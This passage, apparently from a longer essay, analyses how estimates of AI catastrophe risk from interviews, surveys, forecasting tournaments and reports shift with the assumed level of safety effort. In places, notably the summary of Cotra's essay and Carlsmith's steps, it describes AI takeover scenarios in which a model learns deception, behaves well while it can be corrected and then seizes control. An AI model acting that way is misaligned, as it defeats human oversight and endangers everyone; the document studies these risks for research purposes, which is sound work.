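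In an online comment, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the shifting descriptions. He argued that if there is a 10% chance of AI going badly in any way, and also a 10% chance of extinction through adversarial optimization, then there is no chance of it going badly in any other way. Dai thought that claim was far too strong. He had already complained that published estimates were hard to compare because everyone seemed to include different things in the risk, and he hoped some organization would run a careful survey to collect comparable figures.

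Shah replied that everything he said in the interview was about adversarial optimization, and that the wording about longtermists was the best of the three. He also advised against taking the number too seriously. He might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day or in answer to a slightly different question, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%.

Shah explained why he had answered so narrowly, though he offered the explanation partly as an after-the-fact rationalization. He expects technical safety research to matter mainly for adversarial optimization, and is more optimistic that society can handle the other dangers by coordinating. So when a question mentions doing no further safety research, he thinks of the problem that safety research is meant to solve. The condition in Bergal's question therefore helped determine which danger he estimated.

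The 10% therefore covers only part of the risk of AI catastrophe. Shah left out the possibility that AI serves a small group whose goals then dominate the future. The figure also seems to leave out a scenario he raised in the interview, in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems until they have little say in it.

### How much safety work Shah left in

Shah's reasons for optimism show how much safety effort his baseline still includes. His most important reason was that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically. He expected researchers to respond by fixing the underlying faults instead of patching the symptoms. As a precedent, he said that a great deal of research on fairness followed once someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly. He also expected the institutions building AI to be careful, since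 extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

All of this is safety effort, and most of it had not yet happened in 2019. For his 90% estimate, Shah removed only one group's effort and expected a substantial response from everyone else. He gave no estimate for a world where AI researchers also did nothing about the faults they found.

He did describe a case where they would have no time to act. If AI went from below human level to vastly superhuman within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, "maybe more", although he trusted that number even less than his others. Together with the 10%, this implies that he thought such a jump unlikely, since its probability could be at most 10/70, or about 14%, even if gradual progress carried no risk. Someone who accepted his 70% but thought a jump 30% likely would get a risk of at least 21%, even if they agreed with him about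 how hard researchers would work.

### Shah's numbers with and without longtermists

In an online exchange in 2020, Shah estimated the risk from adversarial optimization alone at several levels of longtermist effort. He called his forecast of 1 in 20 "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10, and said all the estimates were anchored on the 1 in 10.

| What longtermists do | Shah's risk | After his later adjustment |
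|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 10% | about 15% |
| What he expects them to do | 5% | about 9% |
| Surprisingly much | 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 (about 3 to 4%) | not given |
| Work that proves very successful | 1 in 1,000 | not given |

The second row is his forecast. To get the first, he has to add "no action from longtermists" as a special constraint, because he otherwise expects many groups, including longtermists, to argue for caution before any decision as important as building powerful AI. By these numbers, longtermists' expected work halves the risk.

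A surprisingly large effort lowers the risk only a little further. Shah reasoned that extra work by longtermists probably wouldn't lead others to do much more, and that research has diminishing returns. The estimate in the bottom row can be much lower because it assumes success instead of a level of effort.

During the same exchange, Shah reconsidered the possibility of a sudden jump in AI capability and grew more pessimistic about it. He suggested adding about 5 percentage points to the risk without longtermists and about 4 to his forecast, which gives the last column. The change raised his forecast almost as much as the 5 points that removing longtermists had added before, even though the effort he expected from people had stayed the same. Anyone who quoted Shah's 10% as his forecast was overstating it by a factor of two before this adjustment, and was roughly right afterwards only by coincidence.

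The adjustment also affects how Shah compares with Ord. People often cited Shah as an optimist, and in the same exchange he described Ord as more pessimistic than himself. Comparing Ord's 10% with Shah's original 10% hides that difference. The comparable figures are their forecasts, 10% for Ord and 5% for Shah (9% after the adjustment). Even these aren't exactly comparable, because Ord's covers a single century and may include dangers that Shah left out.

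According to Shah, Ord thinks it is clearer not to condition on anything, since it's usually unclear what one is conditioning on. Shah also reported that, in person, Ord liked "without action from longtermists" as a way to make the condition definite, which makes sense because it's easier to imagine a particular group of people stopping work than the world's "level of concern" staying constant for a century. However, Ord's published estimates don't use the phrase, and he gave no figure for that condition in the book or the interview.

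The AI Impacts summary refers to "current" longtermists, while Shah's later figures are for no action by longtermists. A researcher who became a longtermist in 2022 would keep working under the first wording but not the second. If newcomers do a large share of the work, the two conditions could give noticeably different risks.

### Shah's view in 2026

Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published an interview with him that its host, Wiblin, said took place in December 2025. Shah gave no new probability in the interview. He said he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, but that it was plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

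Shah gives two kinds of reasons for this, and they assume different amounts of safety work. The first is that developers train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month at most, so a badly trained model should learn to grab rewards over that sort of period. It is less likely to develop long-range ambitions that would require taking over the world. If this is correct, it holds even with little safety effort. The second reason is that researchers will foresee and address many of the problems, which assumes a great deal of effort. Shah doesn't say how confident he would be with only the first reason.

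In his summary, Wiblin contrasts Shah with most people who work on AI safety, who think AI will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals "without a massive effort". Shah does disagree with them, since he rejects the arguments for expecting such goals. But their estimate is conditional on there being no massive effort, while his outlook already includes a good deal of effort. A researcher could believe that a massive effort is necessary, expect one to happen, and make a forecast as low as Shah's.

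Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about what had changed their minds on safety. Shah told 80,000 Hours that, with perhaps one exception, they all named an improvement in AI's abilities, such as the release of GPT-4. This is some evidence for his and Ord's expectation that people will become more concerned as the technology advances.

Concern does not always lead to safeguards, though. Shah said that a company can make only a few safety improvements to a model at a time, because each change may cause problems elsewhere. His team's role is advisory, and Google's chief executive can overrule it. He also expects companies to find ways out of written commitments, and doubts that governments will use AI to speed up their own work as readily as AI researchers will. Someone who shares his confidence that researchers will notice problems could still estimate a higher risk by giving these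 obstacles more weight.

The baseline Shah endorsed in 2019 removes further work by longtermists but leaves AI companies to respond as expected. This is hard to apply because some people belong to both groups. Shah seems to be one of them, since in the 2020 exchange he referred to the actions of longtermists as "our actions", and he has since come to lead a company safety team. He also called such teams "probably the biggest force" in determining what is actually done, technically, to make AI safe. If the baseline removes the work longtermists do inside companies, it weakens those teams, and the risk could be well above what it would be if only outside researchers stopped.

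## What do surveys and reports assume when they state no baseline?

Interviewers could ask Ord and Shah what they meant, but survey respondents usually aren't asked, so the wording of the question is often the only clue to what they held fixed. Most of the questions behind the well-known survey figures don't mention safety effort.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted survey figure is probably a median of 5%, from the 2023 round of a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes that round. About 15% of those contacted took part, and each participant saw at most one of three questions about extinction.

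| Cause in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to AI catastrophe. None of them mentions research, regulation or company safeguards. The natural reading is that they ask for an unconditional forecast, but a researcher who put the risk at 30% if we carry on as we are could also have answered 30% without misreading the question.

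The median in the second row is twice as high as in the first, even though losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause a catastrophe and so can't be the more likely outcome. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that the organizers chose at random who saw which question, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Describing a specific failure apparently makes people take it more seriously, and here it raised the median by 5 points without any change in baseline.

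The survey asked about safety effort separately. Of 1,329 respondents, 70% thought society should prioritize safety research more than it did. The survey did not ask whether they expected that to happen or how much it would lower the risk.

The 2022 round had produced nearly the same result on the first wording, with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7% from 149 people. In the fourteen months between the rounds, researchers' estimates of when AI would reach human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question. Governments and company boards had also begun to discuss safety. Perhaps the effects of these two changes on the answers cancelled out, or perhaps many people give a stock figure that they don't update. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but hadn't published the results by October 2025, so the published answers are now three years old.

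### Bensinger's question about missing research

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would turn out far less valuable than it might have, "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The second asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were roughly 30% and 40%. Both questions cover more than AI catastrophe, because the future could be far less valuable than it might have been even if humanity survives and stays in control.

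In his notes on the first question, Bensinger asked people to compare the actual future with that of a world that made an enormous research effort and was otherwise as similar as possible. His example was ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who get 200 years of subjective time to work on safety well before anyone builds AGI. Answers to the question are therefore not estimates of the risk without additional safety effort, although the question sounds as though it asks for that.

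The answer is therefore roughly a difference between two risks:

answer ≈ R(expected effort) − R(enormous research effort)

A respondent who put the risk at 30% on the expected course and 10% with the enormous effort should have answered 20%, the difference between the two. One who thought disaster 90% likely either way should have answered close to zero, despite being far more worried. One actual respondent answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, explaining that technical research was necessary but that the world also needed a major effort on much else. The 20% median is therefore not these researchers' p(doom).

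Even with Bensinger's notes, respondents imagined different worlds. One, who answered 15% and 30%, asked whether the emulated researchers would build the AGI themselves or give a blueprint to companies that might ignore it. This respondent assumed they would give companies a blueprint, and said that otherwise the first answer would have been about the same as the second. Another, who answered 60% and 80%, wrote "What are the worlds being compared in question 2?" The notes hadn't specified whether the alternative was a world where AI systems somehow behaved as intended or one where humanity seriously tried to make them do so, and this respondent wondered which was meant.

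### What forecasters expected people to do

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence because participants often explain their numbers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting mostly short-range political and economic events. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

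The question set no condition on safety effort. It counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. A permanent takeover that left billions alive would not have counted, so these figures leave out much of AI catastrophe.

The teams' written explanations show that participants supplied their own baselines. One team reported that its optimists expected "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk", while its pessimists didn't seem to think regulation was possible. Another team pointed out that safety research was growing and might produce breakthroughs, but a third thought it was falling behind AI's capabilities. The forecasts therefore use an expected-response baseline, although participants expected different responses.

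After the tournament, the organizers asked some participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. In this smaller group, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption specifies how capable AI becomes but not how people respond to it.

The organizers did specify a baseline when they asked about money. They asked participants how they would divide $50 billion among the risks in a world where nobody was spending anything to avoid catastrophes. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear war and the second largest to AI. When they divided an extra $10,000 in the world as it was, they gave the most to AI. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, although the sums were also very different.

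More recently, in a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's report on the survey, gives a median expert estimate of 2% by 2100 for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. Catastrophe here means AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This includes events from which people could recover, but excludes a permanent takeover that kills no one.

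The experts' explanations suggest that the 8-point difference reflects changes in safety effort as well as more capable AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to trigger protective laws before the death toll reached a tenth of humanity.

The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public. An estimate that held government action fixed at June 10 would have excluded the suspension, but a forecast made that day could have allowed for something like it.

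### The "unimpeded" clause at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He and the moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) explains that they took the first question from the 2023 researcher survey and added an instruction: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention."

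| | AI researchers | Harvard audience |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2023 | March 2026 |
| Respondents | 1,321 authors of AI papers | 89 people who came to the talk and answered both times |
| Stated condition | None | Companies "largely unimpeded" from outside |
| Form of answer | Any percentage | One of seven ranges |
| Median | 5% | 40–60% before the talk |

The instruction removes most outside intervention but keeps whatever safety work the companies choose to do. This resembles a one-group-removed baseline, except that the group is everyone outside the companies and is only partly removed. "External intervention" certainly includes government bans, but it may not include lawsuits, investor pressure, or outside researchers who publish a dangerous flaw. The paper's abstract shortens the condition to "unimpeded AI development", which a reader could easily take to mean that the companies don't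 restrain themselves either.

Kestin and Soares say that the added clause may have raised the estimates. They also mention the self-selected audience, the ranges, and more than two years of progress in AI. Any of these could account for a good part of the gap.

The before-and-after comparison is cleaner because the same people answered the same question twice. After about an hour, the median had moved up to the 60–80% range and the mean had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%. The condition in the question hadn't changed, so it can't explain the rise. Presumably some people found Soares persuasive, and some may have felt pressure to agree with him. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered theirs.

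### Expected correction in Carlsmith's report

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out his reasoning in much more detail than a survey allows. He asks how likely it is that AI systems pursuing power against their designers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He splits the question into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The right-hand column below adds examples of safety effort that could lower each probability.

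| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Effort that could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | Limits on research or computing power |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Liability or bans |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Technical safety research |
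| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Testing and caution before release |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Repairing, containing or shutting down the systems |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | – |

The probabilities Carlsmith gives for each step multiply to about 5%. This estimate includes predictions about people's efforts to reduce the risk, although Carlsmith says he isn't addressing which interventions could reduce it. The fifth step, that humanity loses control, depends on how people respond to early failures. Carlsmith expects that these failures would serve as warnings and that people would try to correct the problem, and he discusses why competition or very fast progress might defeat them. He gives this step 40%, so he thought humanity would more likely than not keep control even after a trillion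 dollars of damage. The third and fourth steps also depend on how much safety research people do by 2070 and how careful they are about release.

The 5% is therefore a forecast, although it covers only one route to catastrophe and stops at 2070. If the fifth probability were 100%, meaning nobody ever contained a failure of that size, the product would be about 13%. If a lack of safety research also doubled the third probability to 80%, the product would be about 26%. Carlsmith endorses neither figure, but they show how much his low estimate could depend on work others have yet to do. He raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022, so the 5% is now mainly of historical interest.

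A summary can easily obscure the correction step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's steps as a set of related claims, the fifth of which is that misaligned power-seeking "will lead to permanent human disempowerment". In Carlsmith's version, some of the power-seeking scales up that far, which makes it clearer that people can act between the damage and the loss of control.

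When Carlsmith circulated a draft in 2021 that put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, Bensinger thought this was far too low. He wrote that he would expect a catastrophe by then from simply extrapolating "if no exciting surprises happened", though he added that there was a decent chance of such surprises. His expectation was conditional on no surprises, while Carlsmith's number already allows for good news, so the two were partly answering different questions. Most of their disagreement was probably real, however, since Bensinger objected that even 95% confidence in avoiding this catastrophe was unreasonable.

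That argument led to Bensinger's survey. He had claimed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would assign a probability above 10% to a permanent, drastic loss caused by unsolved technical safety problems. Shah doubted it and asked if he wanted to bet. Of the 19 survey respondents who did technical or strategy research at those organizations, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10% on the first question.

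### Could unstated baselines explain the disagreement?

Suppose all 1,321 AI researchers who answered the first wording in 2023 had identical beliefs. Each puts the risk at 5% when taking expected responses into account, and at 50% if safety effort stopped. If three-quarters of them answered 5% and a quarter answered 50%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.25%, almost exactly what the survey found. The same median and mean would result if a quarter of the researchers were much more worried than the rest, so these two figures are not enough to determine whether respondents held different beliefs or interpreted the question differently.

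Differences in baseline probably don't explain the full range of answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Moving an estimate from 1% to 70% would take a factor of 70. Changing the baseline roughly doubled Ord's total risk and Shah's AI risk, and it raised the invented researcher's 12% forecast only fivefold, even though those numbers were chosen to show a large effect.

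Kauk also put the question, word for word, to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, so the missing baseline didn't produce a wide spread this time. But the answers could still rest on different baselines. The models mentioned experts, forecasters or surveys in 18% of their explanations, and they were probably repeating published figures, which mix forecasts with conditional estimates.

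Forecasters can also disagree with each other because they expect different amounts of safety effort. In principle, this could explain the whole gap in the 2022 tournament. Suppose everyone agreed that the risk of extinction by 2100 was 0.3% with effective regulation and 6% without it. A forecaster who was almost 99% sure of effective regulation would say 0.38%, and one who gave it a 53% chance would say 3%, even though they disagreed only about how likely effective regulation was. The teams' explanations suggest the gap had other causes too, because forecasters also argued about when AGI would arrive and whether anything could kill people in the most remote places on Earth.

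A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, makes this explanation harder to sustain. It brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others skeptical, who spent weeks looking for the reasons they disagreed. The median chance they gave of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. If the two groups agreed about the risk at every level of safety effort, at least one plausible level would have to carry a risk of 20% or more. The skeptics could then give all such levels a combined chance of at most 0.6%, which would take extraordinary faith in governments and companies to avoid them.

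Expected responses did matter to some participants. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the attention that AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. But the answer to one of the best short-term questions participants found for testing their disagreement would close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. The groups were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm could occur and how severe it could be.

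Other explanations have nothing to do with baselines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were the least worried. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material for participants listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the experts may have stayed close to them.

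Differences in how surveys collect answers can matter as much as a change of baseline. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 75 safety and governance researchers, many from the same organizations that Bensinger surveyed nine months later (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The researchers' median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was about 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median for Bensinger's second question was 30%, even though it left out deliberate misuse, which Clarke and colleagues included. Neither question specified a level of safety effort.

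One possible reason is that Clarke and colleagues offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Another is that MIRI staff made up about 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey and about 2% in Clarke's. The MIRI respondents' mean answer to Bensinger's second question was 80%, compared with about 21% for the OpenAI respondents.

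Comparisons over time have the same weakness. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The 2026 panel gave 2% or 10%, depending on the speed of progress. Four years of safety work might have lowered the estimates, but the institute also recruited a different panel and attached new conditions to the question.

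A survey can isolate the effect of the baseline only by asking the same people, at the same time, about the same outcome under different levels of safety effort. Clarke and colleagues did this by also asking their respondents to imagine a world where one community did no further work on AI risk.

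## How far does the estimate move when the level of effort is specified?

A few researchers have estimated the risk at a specified level of safety effort. Their estimates change substantially with the level of effort, in one case from 7% to 75%. But the scenarios they compare usually differ in other ways too, so the whole change can't be attributed to safety effort.

### Two low-effort worlds

In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*. The essay describes a hypothetical company racing to deploy one very capable model, which it trains by having people rate the model's work on many kinds of tasks. The company makes only a "naive" safety effort. When the model visibly misbehaves, engineers train the behavior away and then take its good conduct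 as evidence that it is safe.

Cotra argued that this training would reward the model for whatever earned high ratings, including deception when raters made mistakes. A model that understood its situation could behave well while people were able to correct it, then take control once they weren't. She thought takeover was the likely result. She wasn't predicting that companies would be this careless, and she went on to discuss what else they might do.

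This baseline includes some safety effort, because the company fixes the faults it can see. Cotra specifies only the kind of effort, so the amount can grow. A company could hire ten times as many raters and still fall within her assumption.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, instead described a low-effort world as one in which the research fields and communities focused on existential risk from misaligned AI barely grew from then on, in numbers or influence, and had no very surprising insights. He thought humanity would still have a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover, partly because the first roughly human-level systems might be easy to align, in which case modest improvements to existing methods could be enough. But he thought that chance was nowhere near good enough.

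Karnofsky's condition holds one group at its 2023 level and leaves AI companies and governments free to respond. This is milder than Shah's condition, which removes all further work by longtermists. Karnofsky's condition also went out of date quickly, because the number of people working full-time on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025.

Cotra's "likely" and Karnofsky's "nontrivial" are too vague to show how much the risk changes with effort. Cotra sounds much more worried, but someone who put the risk at 70% for both levels of effort could agree with both of them.

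### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover in five worlds that differ in how much political will there is to address the danger. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and later co-wrote *AI 2040*. His estimates range from 7% in the world with the most political will to 75% in the world with the least. The online discussion of the post includes estimates for the three worlds in between and a probability for each of the five worlds.

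| Plan | Safety effort | Chance of this world | Takeover risk in it | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety | 10% | 13% | 1.30 points |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety | 25% | 20% | 5.00 points |
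| D | A small team inside the company gets limited computing power | 45% | 45% | 20.25 points |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15% | 75% | 11.25 points |

Each world's contribution is its probability multiplied by the risk in that world. For Plan D, that is 0.45 × 45%, or 20.25 percentage points. The five contributions add up to 38.15 percentage points, so the average risk is about 38%.

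The risk under each plan and the chance of each plan are judgments, and the 38% is calculated from them. It is a forecast of the kind described earlier, averaged over several courses of effort, so none of the five worlds has a 38% risk. Plan D contributes more than half of the total. If Plan D's risk were 30% instead of 45%, the average would fall to about 31%. Halving Plan A's risk would lower the average by less than 0.2 percentage points.

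The average also depends on the probability assigned to each world. Weighting all five equally gives 32%, and moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan E gives 41%. The 38% figure is therefore safer to quote as the average implied by these particular weights than as Greenblatt's own p(doom).

The 13% risk for Plan B is one of the more doubtful figures, because the plan requires the United States to keep a long lead while it slows down. If Chinese companies kept pace, much of the time set aside for safety would disappear. But because Plan B has only a 10% chance, doubling its risk to 26% would add 1.3 percentage points to the average.

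The drop from 75% to 7% reflects more than additional safety research, because Plan A also includes ten years of delay, government involvement and international cooperation. Governments that agree to wait ten years have probably seen something alarming, so the systems in that world may be more dangerous than average. If so, the same measures would bring the risk even lower in a typical world.

### AI 2040 gives risks for most of its plans

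*AI 2040* uses similar letters for its own plans. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A without expecting governments to adopt it, but presents its description of what would happen if they did as a prediction. The risk under Plan A is therefore an estimate conditional on adoption.

Lifland's figures for the race and the slowdown, quoted earlier, come from a supplement that covers five plans. The table below gives the risk of misaligned takeover under each, calculated from the numbers Hamamoto reproduces. "Takeoff" here means the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

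| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Takeover risk | Authors' chance of it happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown with open research | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's program and spends the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation and measures such as export controls buy time | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
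| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

There is no figure for Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi explains that the authors sympathize with a halt but think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. He says the world was on Plan D before Mythos, an Anthropic model that drew a surprising response from the US government, and mostly still is. If he is right, Plan D is the closest of these plans to business as usual, though the world has already departed from it slightly in 2026.

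The risks are Lifland's, while the last column gives the range across five authors. The middle of each range can be used to make a rough forecast. The five midpoints add up to 89.5%, which leaves 10.5% for Plan S and anything else. Weighted by those midpoints, the average risk across the five plans is about 61%. The overall forecast would be about 54% if the remaining worlds were all safe, and about 65% if they all ended in takeover.

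That is well above the 38% from the earlier table, even though both sets of plans range from international cooperation to almost none. The difference comes mostly from the risks rather than the weights. If Lifland's risks for Plans A to D replace those in the earlier table, with the same weights and Plan E still at 75%, the average rises from 38% to 66%.

Greenblatt's and Lifland's versions of Plan D sound similar. Both describe a small amount of safety work inside companies that mostly don't prioritize it, yet Greenblatt puts the risk at 45% and Lifland at 75%. Some of that gap is probably disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The gap for Plan A, 7% for Greenblatt and 28% for Lifland, is harder to interpret because the two estimates assume different things. Lifland assumes that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029, so his 28% should include deals that collapse and slowdowns that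 governments manage badly. Greenblatt's Plan A includes ten years of lead time by definition. Lifland's estimate is like a drug trial result that counts everyone who was prescribed the medicine, while Greenblatt's is like one that counts only those who took it.

Co-authors disagree about Plan A. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize for 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%. He may have meant a different set of outcomes from Lifland, who estimated the chance of misaligned takeover and gave a median across different ways of carrying out the plan.

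Kokotajlo was also counting on AI to do a great deal of safety work. He thought ten years of research by humans alone probably wouldn't solve alignment, but a huge number of trustworthy, human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, plausibly could in a few years. In his view, a version of Plan A that held the amount of human research fixed and left out the AI research would be much riskier.

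Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. According to thezvi, Soares thinks its best chance is to produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown. The risk assigned to Plan A would depend partly on whether such a switch counts as success for Plan A or as a different plan.

### Turning a total risk into a monthly limit

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several ways for the US government to slow domestic AI development. One is to regulate how companies use their computing power, for example by requiring at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Another is to set a maximum for each company's probability of causing a catastrophe in the coming period, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

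Gan points out that fixed shares of computing power determine how fast AI develops and let the risk vary with how well safety research works. Under a limit on risk, companies instead have to slow down or do more safety work until they meet the limit, so an estimate of the remaining risk doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of effort.

The project illustrated the risk limit with numbers it offered "for the sake of example". In this example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task, and the risk of irreversible takeover during those months is 75%. With enforced limits, the risk falls to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The project said this means an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month for three leading companies.

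To check the last step, it isn't enough to divide 40% by the number of months, because a catastrophe can happen in a given month only if it hasn't happened already. The usual method is to work with hazard, the rate at which catastrophe strikes among worlds that have survived so far. Hazards add up over time and across companies, and a total hazard H corresponds to a probability P through

P = 1 − e^(−H), or equivalently H = −ln(1 − P).

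A 40% risk corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.511. Dividing that by 54 company-months (three companies for 18 months) gives 0.95% per company per month. The project's "roughly 1%" is right if development still takes 18 months.

However, the limits are meant to slow development, and the project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Adding a full year brings the total to 30 months, or 90 company-months.

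| | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hazard per company that gives a 40% total risk | 0.95% | 0.57% |
| Total risk if each company runs exactly 1% every month | 42% | 60% |

A regulator who used the whole extra year and allowed an average of 1% a month would therefore end up with a total risk of 60%, not 40%. This isn't necessarily an error, because the example leaves out how long development takes under the limits. But a monthly limit determines the total risk only if the length of time is also specified.

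The same conversion better shows how much the limits achieve. At full speed, a 75% risk is a total hazard of 1.386, or about 2.6% per company per month over 18 months. Lowering the risk from 75% to 40% cuts the hazard by 63%, although the probability falls by less than half. Someone who put the full-speed risk at 25% and believed the limits would remove the same fraction of the hazard would expect a 10% risk with the limits in place.

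The project's example allows each company a 1% chance per month of permanently disempowering humanity, which is still very loose by the standards of other industries. The project notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. It adds that even the 1% limit might be very hard to meet.

### What "full speed" includes in Gan's model

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* builds a model around this example. Because the model's results are precise, it helps to separate its inputs from its outputs.

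| Kind of number | Examples |
|---|---|
| Judgments taken from the AI Futures Project | 18 months at full speed; 75% risk at full speed; 40% with enforced limits; room for a year's delay |
| Assumptions Gan adds | Computing power doubles every six months; 5% of it goes to safety; half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power |
| Values fitted to the judgments | Each month of safety research at the normal rate removes 8.3% of all later hazard |
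| Results | How much risk remains under a given policy, and how productive safety research has to be for the policy to work |

Gan gets the 8.3% by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess of a 40% risk, not by measuring how well safety research works. He represents the enforced limits as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its normal rate. Waiting adds a hazard of 0.018. A 40% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 0.511, so the year of research has to cut the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or by about 8.3% a month. If the guess had been 60%, the same calculation would give about 3.6% a month.

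"Full speed" in this model includes a good deal of safety work. Computing power doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in 18 months, as does safety's 5% share. Yet in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which uses the same equations, a fixed safety share adds the same amount of safety knowledge every month. The model therefore assumes that safety research needs rapidly growing resources to progress at a steady pace.

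This makes it possible to see what happens when safety gets a frozen amount of computing power instead of a frozen share. Learning proceeds at a speed of

0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

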